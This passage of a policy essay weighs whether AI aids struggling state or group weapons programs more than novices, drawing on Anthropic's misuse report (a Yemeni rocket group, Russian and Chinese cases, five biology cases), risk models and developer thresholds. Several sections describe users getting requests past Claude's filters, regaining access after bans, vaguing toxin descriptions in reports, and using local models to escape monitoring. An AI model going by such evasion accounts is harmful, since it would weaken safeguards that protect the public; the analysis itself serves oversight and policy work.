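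The design also has weaknesses. Two laboratory problems are rarely equally hard, so researchers would have to test them on other experts first or vary which problem each person does with AI. An expert who starts with AI may also learn something that helps on the second task, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Each person has to give up twice as much time, which makes recruiting even harder.

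A crossover trial of individual experts would show whether AI helps trained people, but a weapons program is a team with its own records and habits. For a more realistic test, researchers could give small teams several weeks to get a harmless process with hidden faults working. Romero-Severson and colleagues have suggested making laboratory trials harder with mislabelled samples or missing supplies, so that people have to work out what is wrong. Teams without AI would need to keep their colleagues, textbooks and notes, since a real program would have them.

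## Have weapons developers been caught using AI in this way?

Trials can show whether AI helps people, but not whether real weapons programs use it when their work fails. The best public evidence of whether they do is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It describes cases in which Anthropic stopped people misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the report concerns hacking, surveillance, propaganda and fraud, but six cases involve conventional weapons and five involve biological research that could also be used for weapons. In one of the conventional weapons cases, from Yemen, trained people asked Claude why a test had failed.

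### A failed rocket test in Yemen

The users were a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, which would fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

Anthropic reports that the group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through.

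The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with partners in government and industry. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

The Yemeni case is the closest public match to the claim about struggling programs. The group had already made and fired a rocket, and it wanted help with troubleshooting. According to Anthropic, the users in this case and three of the other weapons cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

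The case also counts against the idea that a secret program would be too cautious to describe its problems to a foreign company's chatbot. The group hid what its software was for, but it still quickly asked for help. Aum's leaders, by contrast, tried to recruit a Russian engineer to fix their sarin plant and never got one. Caution would have been justified, though. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic knew about the failure because the group had asked Claude about it.

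The case is much weaker evidence that the help worked. The group wanted a diagnosis but may not have got a correct one. Claude would have depended on the measurements the group gave it, and a badly made part can bring down a rocket as easily as a software error can. The case also does not show how well the group would have done without Claude, for example by hiring engineers or using another model. Anthropic says it had only a limited view of the wider program. The group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it kept some of its gains after the ban.

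One failed test does not show that a program is struggling, because new rockets often fail and engineers expect to learn from the failures. Information about the people likely to be behind the group gives a fuller picture.

Anthropic does not name the group. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article, that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told El Deeb that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and that they had their own modern production capabilities. He would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, and his statement does not rule out that one team used Claude. The group's location also does not prove that the Houthi leadership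 knew what the group was doing.

If the group did belong to the Houthis, it was part of a capable organisation. According to XCEPT, a research project on conflict, the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 km away and now make many of their weapons in Yemen from smuggled and imported parts.

But their weapons often fail. A UN panel, using Israeli figures, reported that 38 of the 101 ballistic missiles fired at Israel from Houthi areas between September 2024 and July 2025 failed outright, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. If only 20% had failed, about 18 more would have flown properly, without the Houthis building any more missiles. Better troubleshooting could help them a lot. But the Stimson Center considers the tightest limit on Houthi launches to be fuel, which an AI cannot supply and some of which the Houthis have to import.

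The Yemeni projects also involved conventional rather than CBRN weapons. The group needed help with software, which current models are good at, and a rocket test gives a clear result within minutes. A team working on a biological weapon would depend more on practical laboratory work, and might wait weeks for a result it could not interpret. Missiles can carry CBRN warheads, and Iraq had filled some warheads with biological agents by the Gulf War, but Anthropic does not suggest the Yemeni group planned to use CBRN warheads.

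### Weapons cases from Russia and China

Two of the other weapons cases came from Russia and three from China. A small Russian team, probably freelance, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose and strike targets without a human decision. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for restricted goods abroad. In China, one user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, and another built software for planning attacks on air defences. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. A third user collected public information on foreign microwave weapons for briefings to senior officials.

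Only the Yemeni group is known to have carried out a live field test. The Russian drone team ran simulations and loaded its code onto real circuit boards. It told Claude that its funders included the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

The other cases were mostly skilled desk work that Claude made faster, but two involved problems like those that held back earlier programs. The person writing the torpedo proposal had Claude critique each draft as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next one. Aum's scientists had nobody outside their small circle to give them a second opinion. The Moscow buyer used Claude to find suppliers and intermediaries, and both Libya and Iraq had trouble getting what they needed from abroad. AI might therefore help a struggling program with some obstacles unrelated to technical know-how.

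### Five biology cases

Anthropic describes the people in the biology cases as working scientists and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

| Subject of the research | What the scientists used Claude for | What happened, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | A grant application, and later the editing of research documents | Filters blocked the application, but the research continued |
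| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks of study planning, data analysis and writing | Filters kept the work on weaker models, which gave limited help |
| How viruses related to smallpox escape immune defences | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Filters did not block it |
| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Filters let most of the work through |
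| Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Design work on a computer and quarterly progress reports | Filters let most of the work through |

The chikungunya application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Anthropic was concerned partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. In the toxin case, the researcher worked for a national research program and told Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in the progress reports.

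None of the five cases clearly involves a struggling program. The scientists were applying for money, planning studies and designing molecules, and Anthropic does not describe any of them as trying to rescue a process that had failed. The bird flu case comes closest, because the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude and used it to interpret experiments and decide which mattered most, which are also steps in troubleshooting. But the research plan was at a very early stage, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help with data analysis and study design was mainly clerical.

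The cases are better evidence that trained scientists value this kind of help. In all five, people used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and some went to considerable trouble to do so.

Anthropic says the filters let most of the venom and toxin work through because it had designed them to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The researchers in these two cases were specialists working on new molecules, so the filters were not designed to stop them.

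### Was any of this part of a weapons program?

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the published evidence is not enough to tell whether weapons developers have been caught using AI in this way. He told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state biological weapons program.

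To judge that, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions were connected to, and whether other evidence pointed to an active weapons program in their country. He noted that the pathogens in the cases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not proof either, since the American military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops.

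The scientists' efforts to hide their locations are harder to interpret. Koblentz told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but that scientists might also just want the best tools for their work. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already had.

Where everyone has to hide their use of an AI model, secrecy is weak evidence of weapons work. As an invented example, suppose a country where Claude is unavailable has 1,000 biology laboratories, ten of which work for a weapons program. If all ten use Claude secretly, and so do 190 of the others, only one in 20 of the secret users is doing weapons work.

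Some experts were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing such weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report early. She said it gave real-world evidence for concerns that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI to make dangerous pathogens.

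Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, although he found it concerning that a military institution was involved. The five cases do not show that these scientists belonged to those countries' programs, though Weber may be right about the programs themselves.

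Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, as a reason not to be too reassured by a scientist's apparent innocence. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist today could likewise be helping a weapons program without knowing it. This makes it hard to clear innocent-looking research of suspicion, but it is not evidence against any particular laboratory, because an ordinary institute would look the same.

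Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder points out that the company did not say how many had this potential or what they were about.

In the review, even the institutions that worry Anthropic used Claude mainly for ordinary research, which helps put the five cases in proportion. The review cannot show how much weapons work was going on, because dual-use potential is common in biology and only activity that Anthropic could link to an institution was included. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that researchers linked to states of concern regularly get around its restrictions to use Claude in significant dual-use work. It does not take these cases as a sign that an attack aided by Claude is imminent.

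### What other companies and investigators have reported

Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its service to develop biological weapons. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, but those from the past year or so have focused on other problems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams, hacking and covert propaganda. It found that these users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities.

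OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. An October report covered Russian and Iranian ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Both 2026 reports were about propaganda, so their lack of weapons cases does not show that no weapons developer used ChatGPT.

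Journalists have uncovered cases that OpenAI had not announced. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not tell the authorities. The law did not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI told the Journal it reports threats it considers credible.

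The Journal described ChatGPT's answers as suited to a high school student, so these users may have been mostly novices. If so, the case supports the more familiar worry about beginners. It also shows that the public may learn of dangerous use only much later, if at all.

Pearl also describes a New York Times report about Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. Its members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles to jump, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl doubts that AI made much difference, because a good book on motorcycling would probably have helped just as much. Although the example is far from a CBRN weapon, it shows an experienced armed group getting advice on a practical problem and then doing the physical practice, which a chatbot could not do for it.

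Until recently, evidence about secret weapons work came mainly from governments, UN panels and outside investigators, who examined captured hardware and public records. Captured parts can show where a missile's components came from, but they are unlikely to show whether its makers asked an AI about a failed test. An AI company's records can include that question, which, as Anthropic points out, gives AI companies information about weapons programs that governments may lack. Google has also reported on misuse of AI, but the Google publication Anthropic mentions is about attempts to copy AI models, not weapons.

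### How much can a company's own report show?

The evidence about Yemen and the five biology cases comes almost entirely from Anthropic's reports on its own product, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind it. The company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. It had reasons to appear vigilant and to present its models as powerful, but also to play down any harm they had done. It also decides for itself what counts as misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI make such judgements for society without democratic oversight.

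Anthropic's account is more credible because it includes unflattering details. The company admits that its safeguards let through some of the Yemeni group's requests, and that the people behind the service used by the chikungunya researchers regained access within days of a ban.

Anthropic chose its six cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse, so they cannot show how common it is for groups to use Claude to develop weapons. Six cases would mean about 12 such groups in all if Anthropic catches half of them, and about 300 if it catches one in 50. Nobody has published evidence showing which is closer.

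The six cases also cover only Claude. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences was running another model on an internal network at the same time. If a program did all its work on a model like that, no AI company could see the work.

The cases may understate what AI can now do for a program. None of the weapons or biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models overall. In tests that Anthropic published the same day, models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

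Company records may also make programs that use AI look less successful than they are. Anthropic learned about the Yemeni rocket's failure because the group asked Claude why it had failed. If the rocket had flown well, the group would have had less reason to mention the test, and Anthropic might never have heard about it.

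## Is a struggling program a greater danger than a novice?

Even if AI helps trained teams more than it helps beginners, beginners could be the greater danger because there are so many of them. The comparison depends on how many actors of each kind exist, how likely they are to try to make a weapon, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for risk, multiplying the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. Nobody knows most of these numbers, so any calculation has to use illustrative ones.

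### Three hundred novices and a fifth of an expert

The argument that novices matter more is based on their greater numbers. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people. If 200,000 people in that country have biology PhDs and are no more murderous than anyone else, the expected number among them is 0.2.

Suppose also that all of these experts would succeed, which gives 0.2 successful attacks. The 300 novices would match that if each had a 0.2 ÷ 300 chance of success, or about 1 in 1,500. If each novice's chance were higher, novices would account for more successful attacks than the experts.

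The result changes if experts are more likely than novices to try. Righetti's model of lone attackers assumes that people with PhDs in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to try in a given year as people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. With that ratio, the calculation gives two murderous experts, and novices would need about a 1 in 150 chance of success.

In the table, the first figure is for today, and the second is the same model's estimate for a scenario in which a future AI helps attackers with both laboratory work and planning.

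| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Number per million who would try each year | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Approximate share of the total risk | 70%, then 18% | 23%, then 63% | 8%, then 19% |

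The last row is the product of Righetti's figures, including the chance (67% for PhDs and 33% for the others) of getting past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

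On these figures, trained people account for most of the risk from lone attackers today, but AI would shift most of it to graduates, whom several companies' policies would class as novices. This is a serious argument for the focus on novices. However, the shift depends on the scenario's assumption that AI gives graduates a large gain in the laboratory, and the largest trial of mid-2025 AI models did not find such a gain. The risk model also leaves out states and groups the size of Aum Shinrikyo.

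### Groups recruit experts, and states assign them

The calculation assumes that murderous intent occurs at random among individuals. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises a similar idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk: the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and AI could give the second group the skills of the first.

A weapons program already combines expertise with intent. A government that assigns 500 biologists to a program has 500 experts working on a weapon, even if none of them would have attacked anyone alone. Some may not know what the work is for, as happened at the Soviet organisation Biopreparat.

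Armed groups recruit trained people too. Peter Bergen, an American terrorism analyst, describes the evidence in CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2006 he and a colleague studied 79 people behind five major jihadi attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or technology. In a later study of 335 extremists of several ideologies, engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university. But engineers are not biologists, and neither study shows how many trained people would join a group that wanted a CBRN weapon.

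Recruits and money are not enough either. At its height the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. Bergen reports that it made mustard gas only at fairly low concentrations, and he judges that it never had an effective program for such weapons.

Organisations do have an advantage in turning advice into results. Chan and colleagues point out that organisations can pool skills and equipment, while a lone attacker who gets help with troubleshooting still has to do the physical work. Organisations also persist for longer, which matters because troubleshooting help is useful only to people who keep going after a failure. Righetti estimates that about a third of lone attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Aum kept trying for five years, and Iraq's nuclear program ran for about nine.

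### How the number of steps changes the answer

*Who Should We Fear More* found that novices' numbers matter most when the task is short. Montague (2023), replying to that paper, describes it as arguing that weak actors as a class are most of the danger, but the paper's summary limits that result to tasks with few steps.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 novices and one struggling program are all trying to make a weapon. Without AI, a novice has a 10% chance of getting each step right, and the program has an 80% chance. Very good AI help raises these chances to 50% and 90%.

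| Steps | Novice successes without AI | Program successes without AI | Novice successes with AI | Program successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.64 | 250 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 63 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 0.17 | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| 12 | Almost none | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Without AI, the program is more likely than novices to produce a weapon once the task has four steps. With AI, novices remain the more likely source until the task has 12 steps, but this depends on AI helping them enormously at every step. If AI raised their chance of success at each step only from 10% to 20%, the program would be the more likely source from five steps onwards.

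AI may not help with every step, because some steps are mainly physical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that even a very large improvement in the steps that depend on information may barely change the overall chance of success if the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. Novices are usually in this position. A program with laboratories and technicians has a better chance at the physical steps, so good advice can help it more. Libya's program was an exception because it was weak at almost everything.

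### What experts told the Vienna study

In *Revolution or Evolution*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked experts how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The year-long project, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, began with a literature review and interviews, followed by a survey of about 150 questions on every stage from research to delivery. Experts then discussed the results and possible futures at a workshop.

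For most core questions, 20 to 42 people answered about nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 about biological weapons and 17 to 34 about chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies. Bajema and Zarka prioritized people who advise or support governments because there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programs.

The study calls AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The experts interviewed for it thought that states with strong technical expertise and ample resources would gain the most. Such states can build their own AI models and train them on secret data. For armed groups and less capable states, AI would mainly make public information easier to find and understand. Many of the experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers.

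This supports only part of the claim about struggling programs. The experts agreed that novices gain little, but they ranked the most capable states first, ahead of the programs in the middle.

The study's appendix, by contrast, lists mid-level actors, such as scientists who lack knowledge of weapons, as gaining the most in biological and chemical weapons. For nuclear weapons, it predicts that AI will matter more to states starting out than to established nuclear powers, which have already perfected their designs. Bajema and Zarka do not explain the difference. The experts may have considered who is best able to use AI when judging biological and chemical weapons, and who has the most left to learn when judging nuclear weapons.

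Both findings are expert opinion from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The first also rests largely on custom-built AI, whereas a struggling program might need only a good general model. The actor that gains the most from AI is not necessarily the one that becomes the most dangerous. A state with hundreds of working warheads becomes only slightly more dangerous if AI makes them more reliable, whereas a state's first warhead completely changes its neighbours' situation.

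Bajema and Zarka's main criticism of the wider debate is that it focuses on what people could do with AI and neglects what they want to do. They call intent the "linchpin". They argue that information about biological weapons has become easier to find over the past 30 years, but few armed groups have gone beyond interest. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control.

Most novices would never try to build a weapon, which weakens the case for worrying about them. This argument applies less to struggling programs, because a program that is already trying to build a weapon has shown that it wants one, though not that it would use it.

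### Having a weapon and using it

A novice who wants to commit mass murder would presumably use a weapon as soon as it was ready, but a state may want one to frighten its enemies or protect its rulers, and never use it. The table adds this difference to the comparison, again with invented figures.

| | Novices | Struggling programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number trying to make a weapon | 300 | 10 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
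| Chance of using the weapon | Certain | 1 in 50 |
| Deaths in an attack | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 30 | 400 |

Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success and raises a program's from 20% to 30%. Novices then add 30 expected deaths and programs add 200. But if only one successful program in 1,000 would use its weapon, programs add just ten. Novices would also add more than programs if AI multiplied their chance of success by ten, with 270 expected deaths against 200. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how often a program would use its weapon and how much AI helps novices, both of which are very hard to estimate.

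Deterrence is the main reason to expect states to hold back. A government has territory, cities and leaders to lose, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on biological weapons that could kill a large share of humanity, estimates that states are about as likely to use such weapons deliberately as nuclear ones. The essay attributes most of the overall risk to non-state actors, and more than 80% of the risk from state programs to accidents and unauthorised releases. It describes these figures as rough guesses.

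In August 2026 the research institute RAND sorted possible biological attackers into six types. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND found that governments can often block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. They mostly can't do this to a state program, but they can deter it. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

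The police repeatedly interrupted Aum's work but did not deter its leaders. Such groups have been rare, but a struggling one may be more dangerous than a struggling state with the same skills, because it is much more likely to use any weapon it makes.

Deterrence also has limits with states, since it works poorly if a government thinks nobody will be able to tell who was responsible for an attack. Bajema and Zarka report that interest in biological weapons has moved from the battlefield towards covert and targeted attacks, which would probably kill fewer people but might be more tempting. Intentions can also change in a war. Iraq used its chemical weapons during its long war with Iran, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more wars among smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.

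A weapon can also do harm without being used in an attack. Its owner can threaten people with it or lose control of it, and neighbouring countries may start their own programs.

### Would a secret program trust someone else's AI?

AI does not make a weapons program more dangerous if the program avoids using it for fear of being discovered. A hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A program that described a failure to such a model might reveal what it was building and how far it had got. The group in Yemen took that risk and was found out.

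An open-weight model removes most of a program's risk of being detected through its use of AI. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that capable models people can run on their own hardware, such as China's DeepSeek, have made it impossible to detect misuse for CBRN weapons, enforce safeguards or monitor users. Its argument concerns non-state groups, but governments can buy computers more easily.

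Open-weight models usually lag somewhat behind the best hosted ones. The lag might matter to someone planning an attack next month, but a program that has been failing for five years can wait a year for a better model. Such a program is also more likely than a novice to have the staff and equipment to run a large model.

A private AI model may even be safer for a secret program than a human adviser. Khan's network exposed its customers to foreign intelligence agencies, but a model on an isolated computer cannot defect or sell the same advice to a neighbour. The program might still worry that a foreign developer had built the model to give wrong answers on weapons, and staff who were stuck would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

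Armed groups have few reasons to adopt such tools more slowly than states. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* finds that they seldom invent technology but readily adopt what is already on sale or has worked for others. Bergen describes a Cambridge researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who reported that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had come to train them in using it.

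Secrecy is therefore more likely to change which AI a program uses than to stop it using AI. It also makes the danger harder to measure, because a company can see the novices and careless programs that use its service but not the careful ones.

### Nuclear, chemical, conventional and biological weapons

For nuclear weapons, a struggling program is clearly the greater danger. A novice cannot get the material for a bomb, and AI cannot produce it. Before the September 11 attacks, a Pakistani nuclear scientist met Osama bin Laden and showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb, but Bergen stresses that a sketch is far from a weapon. AI might help a state build its first bomb months or years sooner. The chance that the state would use it is low, but the harm if it did could be enormous.

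Struggling programs are probably the greater danger with chemical weapons too. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so killing many people generally takes large quantities, which favours an organisation over an individual. Iraq and Aum both used the chemical weapons they made, so there is less reason to assume that a successful program would hold back. The Vienna study's appendix also predicts that people with some background in chemistry will gain the most from AI.

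Conventional weapons give the claim its strongest support. States and armed groups use them routinely, and a failed test gives quick and fairly clear results. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a study that found Boko Haram using AI for "weapons troubleshooting", the kind of help the claim is about. Novices use AI for this as well. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build a bomb.

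A novice who wants to kill people has easier methods than building an unusual weapon, and such a weapon is not always deadlier. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died in the anthrax attacks of 2001. Better troubleshooting helps a group that makes rockets more than it helps someone who can buy a rifle. A conventional attack usually does much less harm than a CBRN weapon could, though frequent attacks can make up for some of the difference.

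For biological weapons, the answer depends on whether the disease is contagious. If it isn't, the comparison is much like the one for chemical weapons. If it is, the harm depends little on the size of the attacker's organisation, and a single success by a novice could kill as many people as one by a state. States also have reasons not to use such a weapon. CNAS (2024) considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

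The focus on novices is therefore easiest to defend for contagious diseases. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) welcome the attention AI companies give to pandemics, but they argue that concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" has left states and armed groups dangerously under-examined, and that pandemic viruses are a poor guide to other threats.

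In Righetti's scenario where AI helps lone attackers, the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic rises by about 0.9 percentage points, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. To match this added danger from novices, AI would have to raise the yearly chance that some program causes an equally deadly epidemic, deliberately or by accident, by about the same amount. That increase is small, but states have rarely wanted a weapon that could spread to their own people. It is still possible, since the Soviet Union did work on contagious weapons.

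## What would the claim change in safeguards and policy?

AI developers decide how strongly to protect a model partly by considering whom it could help and with what. If struggling weapons programs are a serious risk, developers also need to consider trained people who are failing to make a weapon that already exists. Developers' published thresholds mostly don't cover such people, although some newer safeguards do affect them.

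### Who falls between the thresholds?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two capability thresholds for weapons. The lower one covers "non-novel" weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

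The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole process, from designing a weapon to using it. There may be only a few hundred such specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities.

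| | Known chemical or biological weapon | New chemical or biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | Lower threshold | No threshold names them |
| Well-resourced team with trained people | No threshold names them | Higher threshold |

A struggling program that wants a known weapon belongs in the bottom left of the table. Aum's sarin effort would fit there, since it had a trained chemist and plenty of money, and others had made sarin decades earlier.

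Such a program would still face some safeguards, because once a model has reached the lower threshold, its filters block questions about known weapons whoever asks them. But at that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and fairly small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends safeguards and security that would hold up against well-funded, well-staffed groups only for models at the higher threshold. A program seeking a known weapon may have that much money and staff, while developers prepare only for individuals and fairly small teams.

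An older version of the policy came closer to covering struggling programs. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a threshold added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", without limiting it to new weapons. By early 2026 the threshold referred to expert-backed teams and novel weapons. In May Anthropic replaced that wording with the present test of whether a model can stand in for a scarce specialist. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company called this a clarification, not a substantive change. The new wording still matters for struggling programs, because a team can be stuck because it lacks ordinary engineering experience that thousands of people have.

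Neither threshold covers nuclear weapons, for which struggling programs are most clearly the greater danger, or missiles like those in the Yemeni case. A separate threshold for automated research mentions weapons development, but Anthropic's tests for it currently cover only research on AI itself.

Other companies made similar distinctions in 2025. OpenAI's framework set one threshold for helping novices create known biological and chemical threats, and another for helping experts develop highly dangerous new ones. Google DeepMind's framework referred to actors with low to medium resources, which could include the smaller struggling programs.

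### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, while treating it as having reached the lower one. Specialists in biology and chemistry had worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

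The company based its decision mainly on the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and its plans were too optimistic. It overlooked how errors add up over a long program, sometimes misstated published findings, and drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

A lack of new ideas matters much less to a team making a known weapon than to one inventing a new weapon. The other weaknesses would hinder both teams. Even a rating of 2 might be enough to help some struggling programs, because Aum's virus researcher needed to fill gaps in a neighbouring field when he worked on bacteria. So a model can fall below the higher threshold and still be useful to such a program. Anthropic also placed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold, but thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

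Outside reviewers agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.1 but objected that it depended on very few people's opinions. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it 3 and one rated it 0, for an average of 2. Replacing the chemist who rated it 0 with one who agreed with the other two would have raised the average to 3.

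The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for reporting no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had asked METR to examine the model's ability to do AI research. They wanted new automated tests that would not depend on personal judgement.

The same difficulty came up with the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that it was below the higher threshold but asked what result would have put it above. In Anthropic's planning exercises, no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the new plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a limit fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell how much further these numbers would have to rise. Mowshowitz doubted that the method would give warning before a model crossed the threshold.

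*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests keeping both thresholds but adding warning levels between them, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. These levels would address the risk from struggling programs better than a single test of whether a model can replace a world-class expert. Anthropic already responds informally to capabilities between the thresholds. It restricted Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly in biology than its weaker models, without judging that either had crossed the higher threshold.

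### Tests that leave trained people out

Most tests are designed around the thresholds. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which sets rules for deciding when a model gives novices material help. Participants in the chemical section of their study had to have passed at least one college course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. Even Anthropic's lower threshold assumes more training than that.

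One group planned an imaginary attack with only the internet, and another used the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model contained expert-quality instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

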